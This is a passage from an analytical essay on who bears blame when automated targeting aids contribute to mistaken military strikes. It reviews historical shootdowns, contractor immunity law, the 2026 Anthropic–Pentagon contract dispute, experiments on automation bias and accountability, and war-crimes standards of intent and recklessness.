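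Ding compares this explanation with two older ones. According to normal accidents theory, disasters are inevitable in systems that are very complex and "tightly coupled", meaning that one fault spreads quickly to other parts. According to the theory of high reliability organisations, experienced staff and a strong safety culture can prevent them. Each theory explains part of the *Vincennes* case. The crew had only minutes to act and were using a very complicated system. One officer, who disliked computers, used his screen to hold sticky notes, according to a Newsweek investigation that Ding cites. But Ding argues that the displays would have strained even a better crew, and that designers could have foreseen the confusion. For the Patriot shootdowns, he concedes that false tracks caused by several radars working close together fit normal accidents theory fairly well. The misclassification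 of aircraft as anti-radiation missiles fits it less well, because tests had already revealed the problem.

The third case is the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*, which turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore in 2017, and ten sailors died. The ship's new touch-screen controls let crew members at different stations take over the steering, and in the confusion nobody was sure who controlled which propeller. The modernisation programme had not consulted the Navy's own usability specialists. When the Navy surveyed crews afterwards, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. The captain had been running the system in a backup mode that removed some safeguards, partly because he did not understand the system's automated functions. Ding cites this as evidence against high reliability theory, which treats operators' freedom to depart from procedure as a source of safety. The Navy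 dismissed the ship's top officers, but nobody responsible for the software was held to account.

The last case is the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, when the Air Force scheduled flights with software from its own software unit, Kessel Run. The unit develops programs in short cycles with constant advice from users. When the number of flights overloaded the program, the team fixed it within 12 hours. Ding sees this as evidence that closer contact between developers and users makes software safer.

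The comparison is suggestive but weak. The evacuation lasted 17 days, and a scheduling error differs greatly from a wrong target. If most military software of the period came from waterfall programmes, most accidents would involve waterfall software even if the method were harmless. Measuring the method's effect would require comparing accident rates between systems built differently but used for similar work. The individual histories are more convincing than the general theory because they identify particular design choices and people who objected at the time. Jaffe's story also complicates Ding's remedy, because RCA already had someone with combat experience on the project and his boss could ignore him.

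### Assigning responsibility at the planning stage

One response is to assign responsibilities before anyone writes the software. Opinio Juris' *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle* (2026) argues that discussions of military AI too often treat legal review and accountability as matters for the end user. Many of the most consequential choices come earlier, when an organisation sets a system's goals, decides how much risk to accept and divides the work between people and machines.

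For a target-recommendation system, this would mean deciding during planning whether the software or an analyst must check the age of a record, and naming the official who makes that decision. In the Minab case, some of Central Command's staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old records, while Palantir did not regard finding faults in the intelligence as its job. Putting the responsibility for this check in writing could have exposed the gap before the war.

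Recording who was responsible for each decision would also help courts and disciplinary boards, which struggle to judge decisions that nobody recorded. RCA won the main contract for Aegis in 1969, 19 years before the shootdown. After that long, many of the people who made the important choices will have left, so the records have to show what they knew. One weakness is that an organisation can assign responsibility on paper without giving the person any power. An official who must answer for data quality but cannot delay a launch or pay for a better database would be a convenient scapegoat.

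Closer cooperation could also make the legal position less clear. If developers and soldiers revise a system every few weeks, as Ding recommends, there may never be a fixed specification of the kind that *Boyle* requires. A company could argue that officials approved each change, which might give it more protection than a single meeting would. The relatives could argue that the users approved what they saw on the screen and did not know how the system worked. A record of each decision would help settle the dispute.

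### Whether makers should be immune

The majority in *Boyle* defended immunity mainly as a way to protect the government's choices. Designing military equipment involves trading safety against effectiveness in combat. A hatch or a warning message that makes one accident less likely may slow down a helicopter or a missile crew, and the Court thought that juries should not second-guess the officials who weigh these tradeoffs. It also expected that companies facing lawsuits would either refuse to build what the government had ordered or raise their prices, which taxpayers would ultimately pay. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) gives some support to the point about prices. It reported, five days after the *Hencely* decision, that contractors were poised to reconsider their approach to risk and pricing.

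Justice William Brennan, dissenting in *Boyle*, replied that the approval might be "no more than a rubber stamp" from an official who had not noticed the defect or lacked the expertise to find it. The defence would then protect a company's carelessness rather than a government choice. He also objected that five judges had given contractors a limit on liability that they had sought from Congress for years without success.

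Liability also gives companies a reason to prevent accidents, which weakens the argument about cost. Suppose a company thinks a confusing display has a 5% chance of leading to a claim as large as the Flight 655 settlement. Its expected loss is about $3.1 million, so it has a financial reason to spend up to that amount to remove the risk. Complete immunity would eliminate that reason. The company might add the $3.1 million to its price, but a competitor with a safer display could then charge less. This requires a competitor, and the market for large weapon systems often has very few.

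A maker's immunity is easiest to justify when officials knew about a danger and accepted it for a military reason. The people harmed by that decision may still deserve compensation, but the government should pay it. Immunity is hard to justify when a company left out an inexpensive safeguard that nobody in government had considered, or hid what its own tests had found. *Boyle* roughly follows this division, provided that courts ask whether an official really examined the feature. *Koohi* departs from it by protecting the maker however the defect arose. Since the same ruling also bars claims against the government, relatives of people killed abroad can be left without compensation in both situations.

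### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The makers in all these cases wanted to avoid responsibility for what the military did with their products. In 2026, by contrast, Anthropic got into trouble for trying to limit what the military could do. Its language model Claude was reportedly part of Maven, and the company's contract terms prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the timeline from the court's opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. Anthropic refused to accept this term on 26 February, and on 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply chain risk. The department then ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days.

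On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion, finding that the department had "ample support" for its view of the risk. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security concern. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

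The government's worry has some basis. A company that controls an AI model may be able to alter it or restrict its use during a battle, whereas a company that built a helicopter in 1980 could not change how it flew. Elected governments also have a better claim than a private company to decide which lawful operations their forces carry out. Anthropic responded, in asking the full court to rehear the case, that the ruling put American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree to rehear it.

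Anthropic's terms might not have prevented the strike on the school in Minab, because people approved the targets there. The case matters more for assigning responsibility. If the military insists on deciding every lawful use of a model, it has a weaker argument for blaming the maker when one of those uses goes wrong. The maker would still be responsible for defects in the model and for dangers it failed to disclose. But under *Boyle*, a company benefits only from warning the government about a danger. If it also forbids the dangerous use in its contract, it may now lose the customer.

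## Experiments on automation bias, accountability and blame

Investigators can rarely tell whether the operator in a mistaken strike trusted a machine too much or lacked the time and information to doubt it. Experimenters can separate these explanations because they control how often the advice is wrong, what evidence contradicts it and how long people have to look. They can also hold some participants accountable for their decisions but not others, which comes closest to testing whether punishing operators prevents mistakes.

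### West Point cadets and civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, in May 2025 for *What is Human in Judgment?*, which provides the most recent evidence on future officers. Each cadet judged whether ten aircraft were friendly or hostile from the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. They had seven or ten seconds for each picture. In most rounds, an adviser then offered an answer, and the cadet could keep or change their own. The adviser was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and the instructions described it as either extensively tested or still in training. Its advice was right or wrong at random.

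Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 civilians from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. The civilians were all 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias, the researchers counted how often people switched to wrong AI advice in the five easier rounds, where enough of the aircraft was visible to check the answer against a guide.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
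|---|---|---|
| Right answers in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after receiving advice | 14% | 23% |
| Followed wrong AI advice in the easier rounds (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Agreed that AI is more accurate than people, minus those who disagreed | −6.9 points | +26.6 points |

The adjusted figures account for differences in age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. The real gap between cadets and civilians may be wider, because wrong advice can mislead only people whose first answer was right, and cadets were right more often. If both groups were as accurate in the later rounds as in practice, cadets gave up a correct answer about 11% of the time when the AI contradicted it, and civilians about 35% of the time.

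The civilians scored 52% in practice, hardly better than guessing between the two possible answers, so they had good reason to take advice from a well-tested system. But they switched answers about as often when the adviser was still in training. The cadets switched nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for an untested one, which suggests that they were weighing the advice rather than ignoring it.

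Kahn and colleagues think West Point's military and AI training may explain why the cadets did better, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets all attended one American academy, and 72% of them were men, compared with 43% of the civilians. They also took the test three years after the civilians, when AI tools were more familiar. The course director invited 529 cadets, and fewer than half took part. Comparing new cadets with those about to graduate would better show what the training adds.

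### How often people reject good advice

The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement despite evidence that the machine would do better. Kahn and colleagues report it in 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the civilians', and conclude that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice.

These percentages are probably much too high. They are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, and cadets had 516 of these. The advice was right in about half of those rounds, so 229 cases of aversion would mean that cadets rejected almost nine in ten correct recommendations. More likely, the count includes rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet's first answer and the cadet sensibly kept it. Kahn and colleagues warn that their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence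 in a first answer. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how common aversion is among cadets.

The paper's combat example is also doubtful. The paper attributes the loss of Iran Air Flight 655 to aversion, on the grounds that the crew rejected Aegis's correct identification of the aircraft as an airliner. The crew did overlook accurate data, but Aegis had never identified the aircraft as an airliner.

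### The nine-country survey

The civilians came from a larger experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. People changed their answers after 23% of the recommendations, and more often in the harder rounds. They were more willing to follow a human than an AI when the adviser had been extensively tested, but preferred the AI when the adviser was still in training.

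Willingness to follow the AI was highest among people with about average knowledge and experience of AI, and lower among those with less or more. Horowitz and Kahn had predicted this pattern, on the theory that a little knowledge makes people overconfident. If it also holds for soldiers, a brief introduction to a new decision aid could make beginners trust it too much, and only longer training would correct this. But the experiment compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone through a course, and the statistical models explained only about 2% of the variation in who changed their answers.

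Horowitz and Kahn mainly measured whether people switched their answers, regardless of whether the advice was right. Someone who corrected a mistake after good advice therefore counted the same as someone who gave up a correct answer. The 2026 study improves on this by isolating wrong advice that people could check and by testing future officers.

### Errors with and without an aid

Neither study shows whether people would have made fewer mistakes without any advice. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in an experiment published in 1999, which Skitka describes in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students flew simulated flights in which they had to keep a marker on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another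 six. The students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

Students with the aid missed 41% of the six unannounced events, compared with 3% for students without it. Those with the aid also followed the wrong instructions 65% of the time, or about four out of six on average, although the correct information was on the same screen. Nearly all of them did so at least once, but Cummings (2006) overstated this in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, writing that 39 of 40 people almost always followed wrong instructions.

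The aid was right so often that students who had it still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. A commander who introduces such an aid may therefore reduce total errors while adding a kind that operators would not have made alone. With a weapon, fewer errors can still be a worse result, because one wrong launch may matter more than several slow responses.

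The students underestimated the aid, guessing that its instructions were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Those who felt that it let them off-load responsibility for a task made more errors, with a correlation of 0.66 for following wrong instructions. Skitka asked about this only afterwards, so some students may have blamed the aid to explain a poor performance. But the result fits the idea that people stop checking because they see it as the machine's job, even if they know that the machine can be wrong.

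### Random advice about whom to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found that people changed their minds about killing because of random advice. They asked 135 people to imagine that they were directing drone strikes. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with the symbol of an enemy or an ally. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants identified it as enemy or ally from memory, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot said that it could be wrong, but nobody told the participants that its answers were random. Half of them interacted with a physical robot and half with one on a screen, which made no difference.

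When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58% of the time and their decision about whether to kill 62% of the time. Their first answers had been right in 72% of trials, but accuracy fell to 54% when the robot disagreed. Participants said they took the task seriously. According to *Study*, UC Merced's summary of the research, they first saw pictures of civilians, including children, and of the aftermath of a drone strike.

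Participants used some judgment rather than simply obeying. Those who had first chosen "ally" were less likely to change their minds than those who had chosen "enemy", and those who did change their minds had been less sure of their first answer. Judging from the figures, participants gave up roughly 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones, so they still had some sense of which answers to doubt.

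Whether reversing was unreasonable depends on how accurate participants thought the robot was. Suppose a person is right 72% of the time and believes the robot is right 90% of the time. When they disagree, the person should switch, because the odds are 3.5 to one that the robot is right. Participants could not discover that such a belief was false, because Holbrook and colleagues never told them whether their answers were correct. An operator is in a similar position when commanders supply an aid without stating its accuracy, and much of the fault for misplaced trust would then lie with the commanders.

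The share of people who followed bad advice varied widely across these experiments. One plausible reason is that the advice was easier to check in some than in others. The cadets could compare each aircraft with a guide and had nothing else to do. Skitka's students could see accurate gauges, but the joystick took most of their attention. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of an image.

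### Does accountability prevent errors?

Students seem to make fewer mistakes when they have to explain themselves, at least in short laboratory tasks. Cummings describes an experiment with simulated flights that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000. Participants who had to justify their strategies and results missed fewer events, followed fewer wrong instructions and performed better overall than those who did not.

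*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* found a similar result in a simulated combat task. Fifty-two undergraduates identified targets with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, but accountability eliminated this difference, which suggests it protected people from the aid's unreliability.

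The results for professional pilots were less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed extra accountability on some pilots in a simulated modern cockpit, but it had no significant effect on their performance. When the researchers reanalyzed the data, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance had checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The extra accountability may have added little because pilots already expect to answer for an accident. The same could be true of soldiers, who already know that a mistaken strike can lead to an investigation or a court martial.

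The finding about felt accountability is harder to interpret, because feeling accountable may make pilots check more, or conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason to doubt the first explanation, although its task was choosing job applicants. The 93 participants, mostly students, used a dashboard that rated ten candidates for each of two posts and misjudged three of each ten. Participants could find the errors by opening the detailed pages. One group received only basic instructions. A second group was also told that they were responsible for the decision, had a legal duty to verify the ratings and would have to justify their choices. A third group was warned that similar systems made errors.

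Only the warning led to more checking. The second group were more likely than the first to say that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible, but their recorded clicks and viewing time did not show this. An investigator who relies on an operator's memory of how carefully they checked could be similarly misled, even if the operator is honest.

In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) tested whether accountability works when no supervisor is watching. Forty people shared resources with an automated partner in a computer game. Half expected an interview afterwards, and half believed nobody was collecting data. The two groups differed in how much they shared and in their scores, but not significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. The second group also thought their play did not count at all, so the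 comparison does not isolate the effect of accountability.

Wilkins notes that a review of research on accountability between people found that it helped most when people knew before deciding that they would have to explain themselves, and did not know what their audience wanted to hear. Soldiers usually know what their commanders want. If a commander has taught crews to fire early, expecting to answer to that commander may make them check less.

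No one in these experiments faced prison or the loss of a career, so the results are only indirect evidence about punishment. They give little reason to think that harsher penalties for operators would prevent many mistakes. A more promising approach is to tell operators in advance which checks they will have to explain and what kinds of error to look for. Severe penalties could also do harm that these tasks did not measure, since a crew afraid of prosecution might hesitate to fire at a real missile or hide a near miss that could have warned others. There may still be good moral reasons to punish a reckless operator, whether or not doing so prevents other people's mistakes.

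### Whom people blame

Operators may also feel less responsible when they act through a machine. Cummings calls this a "moral buffer" and thinks it is especially dangerous with weapons that an operator can redirect in flight, from a great distance and within minutes. She says people may treat the computer as another team member and pass some of the responsibility to it.

Cummings's evidence for the effect of distance comes partly from Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, in which an authority figure told people to give someone what they believed were electric shocks. By her account, 70% refused when they could see the victim, but 35% refused when the victim was in a remote place. This supports her point about distance, but it doesn't show that a target recommendation has the same effect, since Milgram's participants had no decision aid. Cummings says that question needs more research.

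Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research that consistently found people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. If this applies to weapons, the public will blame an operator who approved a wrong target more than one who failed to stop a machine from attacking it. A military could then reduce the blame on its operators, without making anyone safer, by letting them veto attacks instead of requiring them to approve each one.

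People may also judge machines by a different standard. In imagined dilemmas where sacrificing one person would save four, people blamed a human more for acting but a mechanical-looking robot more for doing nothing. This difference between human and robot disappeared when the robot looked human. But in these dilemmas either a human or a robot chose deliberately, whereas a mistaken strike involves errors by both a person and a machine.

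None of the experiments on wrong advice asked observers to divide the blame among an operator, a commander and a maker, so they cannot test the anthropologist Madeleine Elish's theory that the nearest human takes the blame for a machine's failure. Researchers could test it directly by describing the same strike to different people and varying one fact at a time, such as whether the maker had warned of the fault or whether the operator had time to check.

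### Warnings, second opinions and pauses

Telling people exactly how aids mislead them is one of the few remedies with experimental support. Skitka tested this in a later study with 144 students, who flew the same simulated flights either alone or in pairs. The aid again gave six wrong instructions. Students with ordinary training followed 3.84 of them on average, while those who had learned about the two kinds of automation error followed 2.59, about a third fewer. The second group still followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions, and they were no better at noticing events that the aid had missed.

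Neither telling students that they must verify every instruction nor adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen made a significant difference. This is a reason to be sceptical when an organisation responds to a mistaken strike by adding a reminder to its software. Kupfer's results also suggest that specific warnings work better than general duties. Patriot crews received no such warning, because the Army's training left out the test results that showed misclassified aircraft.

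Adding a second crew member did not help Skitka's students either. The co-pilot shared the pilot's screen and also had arithmetic problems to do. People also tend to work less hard when they share a task. In an experiment Skitka cites, people made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes on a screen in groups of three as they did alone. Cummings therefore recommends involving as few people as possible in a decision.

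That advice could remove a valuable check if the extra person has different evidence. Skitka's co-pilots had no different evidence, so the experiment is only evidence against duplicating an operator. It did not test adding a second source of information, or giving someone the specific job of looking for evidence against an attack, which the Air Force's inspector general recommended after the Kabul strike.

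The evidence on showing uncertainty is mixed. The cadets responded sensibly when they learned an adviser was still in training, but the young civilians did not. Neither group saw an uncertainty estimate for each aircraft, which would be more useful to an operator than a general description of the system. Kupfer and colleagues also compared a single overall score for each candidate with three separate ratings. People who got the single score spent less time on the page that showed it. Staff might similarly move on too quickly if a target list gives one number for each building.

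These experiments did not directly test forced pauses, an obvious remedy, but they do show that time alone is not enough. Holbrook's participants could look at the image for as long as they liked before answering, and most still followed the robot when it disagreed with them. They had no new evidence to examine, so a longer pause would have given them little except more time to doubt themselves. A pause is more likely to help if the operator must use it to check another source, such as a recent satellite image.

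Another possible remedy is to make operators commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Participants did this in both the aircraft and the drone experiments, and many still abandoned correct answers. They might have made more errors if they had seen the advice first, but neither experiment tested this.

Leaving the final action to a person may keep them more alert. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared a simulated targeting system that did everything itself with one that found and identified the target but left weapon release to the pilot. Pilots responded faster to a separate monitoring task when they controlled the release. This is an argument for requiring a person's consent rather than only allowing a veto, although faster responses to another task do not show that the pilots would have caught a wrong target.

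### Students, short tasks and no real danger

Many of the experiments relied on students, and even the West Point cadets were not yet officers. Professional experience may help people recognise a bad recommendation, but it does not ensure that they will. Wrong advice from a clinical AI system made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, although the less experienced were more likely to follow it. Officers who use a targeting system every day could become better at spotting its errors or used to accepting its advice.

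The experiments also presented far more errors than a working system should. The advice was wrong about half the time in the aircraft and drone experiments. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. An operator who handles 20 recommendations a day from an aid that errs once in 1,000 would see a wrong one about every 50 working days. A laboratory session of an hour or two can't show how carefully that operator would check recommendations on the fiftieth day. It is also unknown how long the effects of a warning or a demand for accountability last.

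Danger is even harder to reproduce. No participant expected to die if they rejected a true warning, whereas the Patriot crew who fired on the Tornado thought a missile was coming at them. Fear could make people accept a machine's warning more readily or examine it more closely. Most participants also worked alone, without a commander pressing them to act or a team repeating a false report.

These differences make it unsafe to apply any one error rate to a real targeting cell. Suppose that five of 1,000 recommended targets are wrong. If staff followed bad recommendations as rarely as the cadets did, they would approve an average of 0.4 wrong targets, but they would approve more than three if they followed them as often as Skitka's busy students did. An armed force could measure its own staff's error rate by planting known errors in exercises and recording how many they catch. Its commanders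 would then know whether human approval was a real safeguard before they relied on it.

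## Legal and moral arguments about fault

An operator's knowledge of a machine's errors matters in law as well as in laboratory studies. Armed forces can breach their duty to check a target through carelessness alone, but a war crime conviction usually requires proof of what the accused knew or intended. A mistaken strike can therefore break the law of war without anyone having committed a war crime. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can fairly be blamed in such cases.

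### The duty to verify targets

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but it accepts the general duty to take precautions as customary law, which binds states regardless of which treaties they have joined. Natali Gbele explains in *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) that "feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including the time, information and equipment available. A Patriot crew is therefore required to do much less to verify a target than staff who can study a building for weeks.

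What is feasible also depends on rank. A junior analyst cannot replace an old database or delay a campaign, but a senior commander often can. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, cites commentators who think the duty to gather information before an attack can reach the highest levels of command. The ICTY committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign wrote that commanders must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating information about targets.

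Gbele argues that commanders must now check the reliability of the decision aid as well as the target. This is sensible, because an officer who sees only what the software has selected cannot tell what it has left out. Marta Bo goes further, arguing in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) that failing to set up an AI platform to use recent data would itself breach the duty. She assumed that such platforms already flag old records. Later press reports suggest that Palantir added such functions only after the Minab strike, in which case staff would have had to check the age of the data themselves.

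To show that a breach of Article 57 is a war crime, a prosecutor must also prove a guilty state of mind, and courts disagree about which states of mind qualify.

### Intent, knowledge and honest mistakes

The International Criminal Court (ICC) applies the strictest test. Under Article 30 of its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, a person is normally guilty only if they acted with "intent and knowledge". They must mean to do the act, and either mean to cause the result or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". They must also be aware of the circumstances that make the act a crime.

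Suppose an officer orders a strike on a house, believing it is a barracks. The officer means to hit the house but does not know that the people inside are civilians, and the crime of intentionally attacking civilians requires that knowledge. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes guilt only if it "negates the mental element required by the crime". Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, points out that an attacker who mistakes a civilian for an enemy fighter has a defence, but one who aims at one civilian and hits another does not.

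At the ICC, an honest mistake can be a defence even if it was unreasonable. Judges may treat an absurd belief as a sign that the defendant is lying. But if they accept that an operator really trusted a wrong recommendation, the operator lacked the knowledge required for a conviction, so the defence is strongest for operators who trusted the machine most blindly.

McFarland, a legal scholar whom Coco discusses, has proposed counting "wilful blindness" as knowledge. This would cover a person who thinks a target is very probably civilian but avoids confirming it. When Coco wrote, no ICC judgment had endorsed the idea. Even if judges adopted it, it would rarely cover an operator with automation bias, who does not suspect that the target is civilian.

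### When a mistake must also be reasonable

Reasonableness matters when a court asks whether a state broke the law of war, or whether a person was negligent. *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) discusses the international lawyer Marko Milanovic's view that a state does not break the law of war if its forces took every feasible precaution and still made an honest mistake. In his view, the state does break the law if the mistake was honest but unreasonable, because a feasible check would have prevented it. He thought the Belgrade embassy bombing was probably an honest but unreasonable mistake.

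American military law also has an offence, dereliction of duty, that does not require an intent to hit civilians. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* argues that it is the most realistic charge for the Minab strike. A prosecutor would have to show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and wilfully or negligently failed to carry it out. This resembles the test the CIA applied after Belgrade, except that a court martial can impose criminal punishment. The offence covers only uniformed personnel, so a civilian official who had cut the staff responsible for checking targets could not be charged with it.

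A mistake of fact can also fail as a defence because of the charge. In 2022, a Dutch court convicted three men of murder over the 2014 shootdown of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 above eastern Ukraine. The court accepted that the missile crew probably thought they were firing at a military aircraft, but held that the crew still intended to bring down the plane and kill the people on board. A soldier with a legal right to attack enemy aircraft could have used the same mistake as a defence.

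### Whether recklessness is enough

A reckless person knowingly takes a serious risk without a good reason. Continental European lawyers use a similar concept, *dolus eventualis*, for someone who foresees a harmful result and accepts it. The Rome Statute's drafters considered both concepts and left them out, and ICC judges have since confirmed that Article 30 does not cover them.

The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia was more flexible. In 2003, it held in the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, that a person who attacks civilians recklessly, but not one who is merely negligent, acts "wilfully", the word Additional Protocol I uses for its gravest offences. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets the Geneva Conventions, takes the same position. But the tribunal was inconsistent, rejecting recklessness as a standard for one form of murder.

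Hathaway and Khan conclude that recklessness is enough under customary law. They attribute the ICC's stricter rule, Article 30 of the Rome Statute, to its role as a court of last resort, which deals only with the gravest crimes and only when national courts fail to act. The Statute also provides that it does not limit other international law. These are good reasons not to treat Article 30 as the rule for every court, but they may make little difference to an American officer. Kumar notes that the US military generally takes "willfully" to mean deliberately, and that its criminal code lists no specific war crimes.

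The law professor Jens Ohlin objects that this broad view of intent would make lawful attacks criminal. Commanders often know that an attack on a military target will kill civilians nearby, and the law permits this if the deaths are not excessive compared with the military advantage. If recklessness counts as intent, Ohlin argues, these commanders would be guilty of intentionally attacking civilians. Hathaway and Khan think that knowing civilians nearby will die is a separate issue from being reckless about what the target is, and the distinction seems sound. An officer who bombs a barracks beside a school knows what the target is, while one who bombs a school without checking is reckless about the target itself. Ohlin's solution, a new crime of recklessly attacking civilians, would avoid the dispute and describe the offender's guilt more accurately, but states would have to agree to it.

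The level of risk that counts as reckless depends on the reason for taking it. The Patriot crew who fired on the Tornado believed they were about to die, so they could justify a high chance of being wrong. Staff who choose a building weeks in advance cannot justify even a small chance of error if checking would take minutes.

A warning can also change how fault is judged. During the 1999 campaign, a NATO pilot bombed a railway bridge just as a train arrived, then released a second bomb that also hit the train. Members of the ICTY committee disagreed about whether releasing the second bomb was reckless, but agreed not to recommend an investigation.

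Lawyers disagree about Minab mainly over what the staff knew. In April 2026, more than 100 US-based experts said the strike probably violated the law of war and could be a war crime if those responsible were reckless. Just Security thought it fell short of a war crime because nobody in the targeting chain appeared to know that the building was a school. Bo thought the failure was so obvious that it would be hard to argue that staff had not at least accepted the risk. Her argument moves too quickly from what they could easily have discovered to what they actually had in mind. The UN mission's later finding of recklessness has the same problem.

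### A worked example: 30 seconds for each target

Suppose a decision aid identifies 240 buildings as enemy command posts and recommends attacking them. In tests, one in 20 of its recommendations was wrong. An officer has two hours to review the list, or 30 seconds per building. She approves a non-urgent attack on a building that is really a clinic, and 12 people die. Comparing the building with a recent photograph and a public map would have taken 20 minutes and exposed the mistake.

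Ten analysts could have checked the whole list in one working day, or 80 hours of work in total. Because this was feasible, the armed force breached its duty to verify, regardless of what any individual knew. Individual liability depends on who knew about the error rate and the workload.

| What the officer knew | What the commander knew | Officer's likely liability | Commander's likely liability |
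|---|---|---|---|
| Her superiors had told her that only one in 10,000 recommendations was wrong | The true error rate and the workload | None, because her mistake was honest and reasonable | Recklessness, where the law punishes it |
| Nothing about the error rate, and she never asked | The workload but not the error rate | Possibly dereliction of duty | Possibly dereliction of duty, with less excuse |
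| The true rate, and that she could take longer | Neither the error rate nor how little time she was taking | Possibly recklessness | Possibly negligence, if a competent commander would have found out |
| The true rate, but she had orders to finish in two hours | Both, and he gave the orders | Possibly recklessness, with the orders as mitigation | Recklessness, where the law punishes it |
| That the building was a clinic | Neither the clinic nor any sign of what she was doing | A war crime, even under the ICC's test | Probably none for her crime |

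The third and fourth rows are the hardest to judge. An officer who knows that one recommendation in 20 is wrong takes a 5% risk with each approval. The ICRC describes a reckless person as one who "accepts the possibility" of a result, and 5% is clearly a possibility. But in a case about people who order crimes, the ICTY required awareness of a "substantial likelihood", which 5% may not reach. Her lawyer could also argue that she could not have checked the recommendation in 30 seconds and that refusing would have meant disobeying an order. A prosecutor would reply that she could have rejected doubtful targets or reported that the review was worthless.

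As with the Minab list, the commander faces different odds, because he should expect 12 of the 240 recommendations to be wrong. If the officer cannot catch the errors in 30 seconds, the commander is almost certain to hit something he should not. If he knows this, a prosecutor at the ICC might argue that he was aware that civilian deaths would occur "in the ordinary course of events".

The defence would probably win that argument. Every commander in a long war expects some mistakes, and the crime of attacking civilians requires an intention to make civilians the object of the attack. This commander wanted to hit command posts. Under a recklessness test, however, he would struggle to explain why he did not wait a day and assign ten analysts.

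The decision aid is equally inaccurate in every row, so its error rate alone cannot establish who is at fault. In the first row, the officer is less guilty because of the false figure, but the people in the clinic are in just as much danger.

### Why command responsibility fits accidents poorly

General McKenzie took full responsibility for the Kabul strike in the everyday sense. Command responsibility in law is narrower. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is guilty if subordinates committed crimes because the commander failed to control them properly, and if the commander knew or should have known about the crimes and did not take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them.

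The "should have known" rule is close to a negligence test, so it seems well suited to a commander who ignored signs that a targeting system was failing. Just Security overlooks this when it requires proof that the commander consciously disregarded information, a stricter test that the Rome Statute applies to civilian superiors.

The main obstacle to holding a commander responsible for a subordinate's act is that the subordinate must have committed a crime. If the operator made an honest mistake, there was usually no crime that the commander could have prevented. In the example, the commander misled the officer about the error rate, which gave her a complete defence and so removed the basis for holding him responsible for her act. A prosecutor would have to charge him for his own decisions instead.

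Buchan and Tsagourias try to close this loophole by arguing that a "crime" can mean a forbidden act even if the person or machine that committed it was not culpable. Coco sees the appeal of the idea but notes that no court has adopted it. It would also stretch command responsibility, which courts usually treat as a failure to control people who are breaking the law. Hathaway and Khan add that the rule does not generally require commanders to design a system that keeps civilian deaths low.

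The Patriot shootdowns would have been a poor case for command responsibility even if the victims had been civilians. The crew who fired on the Tornado followed their rules and believed they were defending themselves. Their superiors made mistakes in training, software and communications, but they did not tolerate a crime.

### State responsibility and compensation without a crime

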